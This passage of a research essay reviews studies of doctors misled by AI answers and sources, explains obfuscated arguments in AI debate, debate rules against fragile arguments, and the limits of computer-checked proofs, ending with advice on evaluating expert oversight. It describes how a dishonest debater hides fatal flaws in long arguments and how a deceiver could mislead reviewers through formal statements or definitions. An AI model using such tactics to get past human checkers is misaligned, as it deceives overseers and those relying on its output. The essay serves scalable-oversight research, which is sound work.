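Doctors can also make mistakes while checking an AI's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer questions alone. The doctors then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

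In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. When doctors thought none of the sources supported the AI, they kept their right answer 23 times out of 25. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it only 8 times out of 23.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign supportive sources, so questions with a plausible source for the wrong answer may have been harder anyway. Even so, the result resembles those of the reading experiments, where a genuine quotation could support a false conclusion. Lay people in Ding and colleagues' experiment rarely looked at citations, but these doctors had to assess them, and doing so seems to have misled some of the doctors.

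*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a larger study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI that explained its predictions lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and here too the explanations did not help them notice the bias.

### The case for trusting experts

One could object that experiments on lay people are weak evidence about professionals, who have the knowledge to spot an error and the tools to investigate it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this objection in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They gave 228 American critical care doctors complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible treatment in advance.

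Doctors who saw a single treatment recommended by an AI chose an optimal one 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 31.8 per cent they would have reached by always following the AI. Doctors without AI chose an optimal treatment 47.1 per cent of the time, though the difference from 56.3 per cent could be due to chance.

However, the share of doctors who chose exactly the AI's treatment rose from 8.0 to 26.8 per cent, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. Many others chose a treatment close to the recommended one, such as a slightly different dose, and that was often better. A doctor can improve a treatment plan by adjusting it, but can only accept or reject an AI's judgement that a tumour is benign. The recommendations came without a written argument, so the experiment doesn't show how well these doctors would resist a persuasive one.

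The planted errors made doctors in the Pakistani trial less accurate even though they had reference material and more than 12 minutes per case. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check independently, and that junior doctors and non-specialists accept more of its mistakes.

Expertise therefore seems to protect people on questions they can check, and experts can check more questions than lay people. But experts have most reason to consult an AI on cases they cannot resolve alone. A specialist may then be in much the same position as Fan and colleagues' participants, who trusted wrong answers to hard exam questions as much as right ones. No experiment has tested that comparison directly.

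### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An expert can even know that a conclusion is false without being able to say where the argument for it goes wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this problem in experiments where people debated physics questions about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The questions had definite answers, but dishonest debaters could often construct an "obfuscated argument", a long argument with a fatal error that their opponents could not locate.

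To build such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The debater then supports that claim with further claims chosen in the same way. After many rounds, the argument contains several false claims, and the debater doesn't need to know which ones they are.

Suppose that an argument has 50 steps, all of them necessary, and each has an independent 98 per cent chance of being true. No step looks suspicious, but the chance that they are all true is:

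0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36 per cent

The conclusion is therefore probably unsupported. Suppose both debaters know the conclusion is false because exactly one of the 50 steps is wrong, but neither knows which one. The honest debater has to admit that any particular step is 98 per cent likely to be right. A judge who checks five steps at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding the flaw, and would have to check 45 to have a 90 per cent chance.

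Finding nothing wrong tells the judge very little. If the judge began by thinking that the argument was equally likely to be flawless or to contain one false step, then after five successful checks the chance that it is flawless is:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53 per cent

The judge can't dismiss an argument just because it is long, either, since honest arguments can be long too. One honest physics argument had around 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater on it.

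Barnes and Christiano use prime numbers to show how someone can be certain that a flaw exists without being able to find it. A quick test can prove that RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, is not prime, without revealing its factors. It must then have a prime factor no larger than its square root. A dishonest debater can split the range up to that root at some number X and claim that there is no prime factor in the lower part and none in the upper part. At least one claim is false, but an opponent who doesn't know the factors may be unable to tell which. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could see through this trick, because testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They found no similar clue in the physics arguments.

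This evidence consists of worked examples. They show why a reviewer's failure to find an error may be weak evidence that there is none, but not how often real experts would fall for such arguments.

### Debate rules that penalise fragile arguments

A later theoretical paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), proposes a debate that puts more of the burden on the person making the argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

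Bob therefore no longer has to find the error in an obfuscated argument. He can give many of its claims low probabilities, and Alice will be unable to show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average using about as much computation as a dishonest Alice. However, an honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn the conclusion, so correct but unstable arguments can be rejected along with false ones.

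*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows what makes an argument fragile. Suppose Alice falsely says that most of the 99 papers on a question support her view. If she claims the support of 66 papers, at least 17 of those claims must be false, because no more than 49 papers can support her if she is lying about the majority. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of exposing a lie. If he checks ten, his chance is about 95 per cent.

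If Alice instead claims only 50 of the 99, a single false claim destroys her majority. Bob might have to check all 50, like the judge of the 50-step argument. Under the rules Li and colleagues propose, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. They also prove that no other rules can do fundamentally better without further assumptions about how human judgment works.

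These are theorems about idealised debaters, and neither paper tests the rules on people. They offer little help with an ordinary mathematical proof, in which every step is necessary and one mistake can ruin the result. For example, an earlier version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own work had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability, and three of the present authors found and corrected it.

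### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof. A human or AI writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and what has already been proved. Neither fluent writing nor the length of the proof makes the check less reliable, so a proof with 50,000 steps is no more open to obfuscation than one with 50.

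This is a stronger check than the tests that Wen and colleagues' programmers ran, because a proof about all numbers covers every case.

The checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people must still judge whether that statement matches what they meant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone writes the formal version so that only one of the two numbers has to be prime, the statement becomes trivial, because the prime can always be 2. A checker would correctly accept a proof of this statement, but the proof would not establish Goldbach's conjecture.

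Definitions can cause the same problem less obviously. In Lean's standard system, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. These conventions are harmless to someone who knows them, but they can change the meaning of a statement that looks familiar. A reviewer also has to check which axioms the proof uses and whether it assumes anything it was supposed to prove.

With formal checking, the reviewer only has to understand one statement and the definitions behind it, instead of following a whole proof. This is usually far easier, but a deceiver could still mislead the reviewer through the statement or the plain-language summary that comes with it. The experiments covered so far don't measure how often mathematicians would notice such a deception. Formal checking also needs a precise statement, and nobody can write one for whether a rash is Lyme disease or whether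 a contract is fair.

### Designing an evaluation of experts

An evaluator should first find out how well the judges in the study can check the questions they will be given. Job titles are a poor guide, since the primary care doctors studied by Xu and colleagues were 11.5 per cent accurate. It is better to have some of the judges answer without AI, using the same tools and time as everyone else, and to ask all of them beforehand how confident they are that they could check each answer.

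The evaluation also needs to include honest and deceptive labels without explanations, alongside honest and deceptive explanations. Different judges should see different versions of the same question. Otherwise, a difference between formats may come from differences between the cases, as it may have in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment.

Planted errors are necessary because natural ones are too rare. At the rate in Chanda and colleagues' study, it would take about 3,000 decisions to get 200 in which the doctor was right and the AI was wrong. But too many planted errors would make the judges suspicious, so most of the advice should still be right. Some natural errors are worth including for comparison.

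For each subject, the results should include how often the judges accepted the AI's wrong answers and how often they were wrong before they saw the AI's output. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) shows why both figures are necessary. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 diagnoses, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong prediction in 93 of those 120 (77.5 per cent). But in 81 of the 93, the pathologist had already been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

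Those 12 switches can look negligible or serious, depending on what the evaluator divides them by:

| Compared with | Share |
|---|---|
| All diagnoses made with AI | 0.2% |
| Diagnoses in which the AI was wrong | 10% |
| Diagnoses in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right | At least 31% |

The last figure is calculated from the published counts, which leave at most 39 diagnoses in that group. It is the best measure of how often an expert gives up a right answer. Another pathology study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), reports that wrong AI advice overturned right assessments at a rate of 7 per cent, and that time pressure did not make this more frequent but seemed to make its effects worse. A reader who does not know what each percentage is a share of could easily take 7 per cent to mean that those pathologists were more resistant.

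Finally, evaluators should not apply an error rate from easy questions to hard ones. Suppose that experts accept 5 per cent of wrong answers on easy questions and 60 per cent on hard ones. On a test with 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, the average acceptance rate would be 10.5 per cent. The rate for a specialist who consults the AI only on hard cases would be more than five times as high.

The AI's accuracy may not carry over to work that is hard to check either. When Sivaraman and colleagues tested their sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations scored better overall than the treatments doctors had given, but this advantage disappeared in the cases where reasonable treatments varied most.
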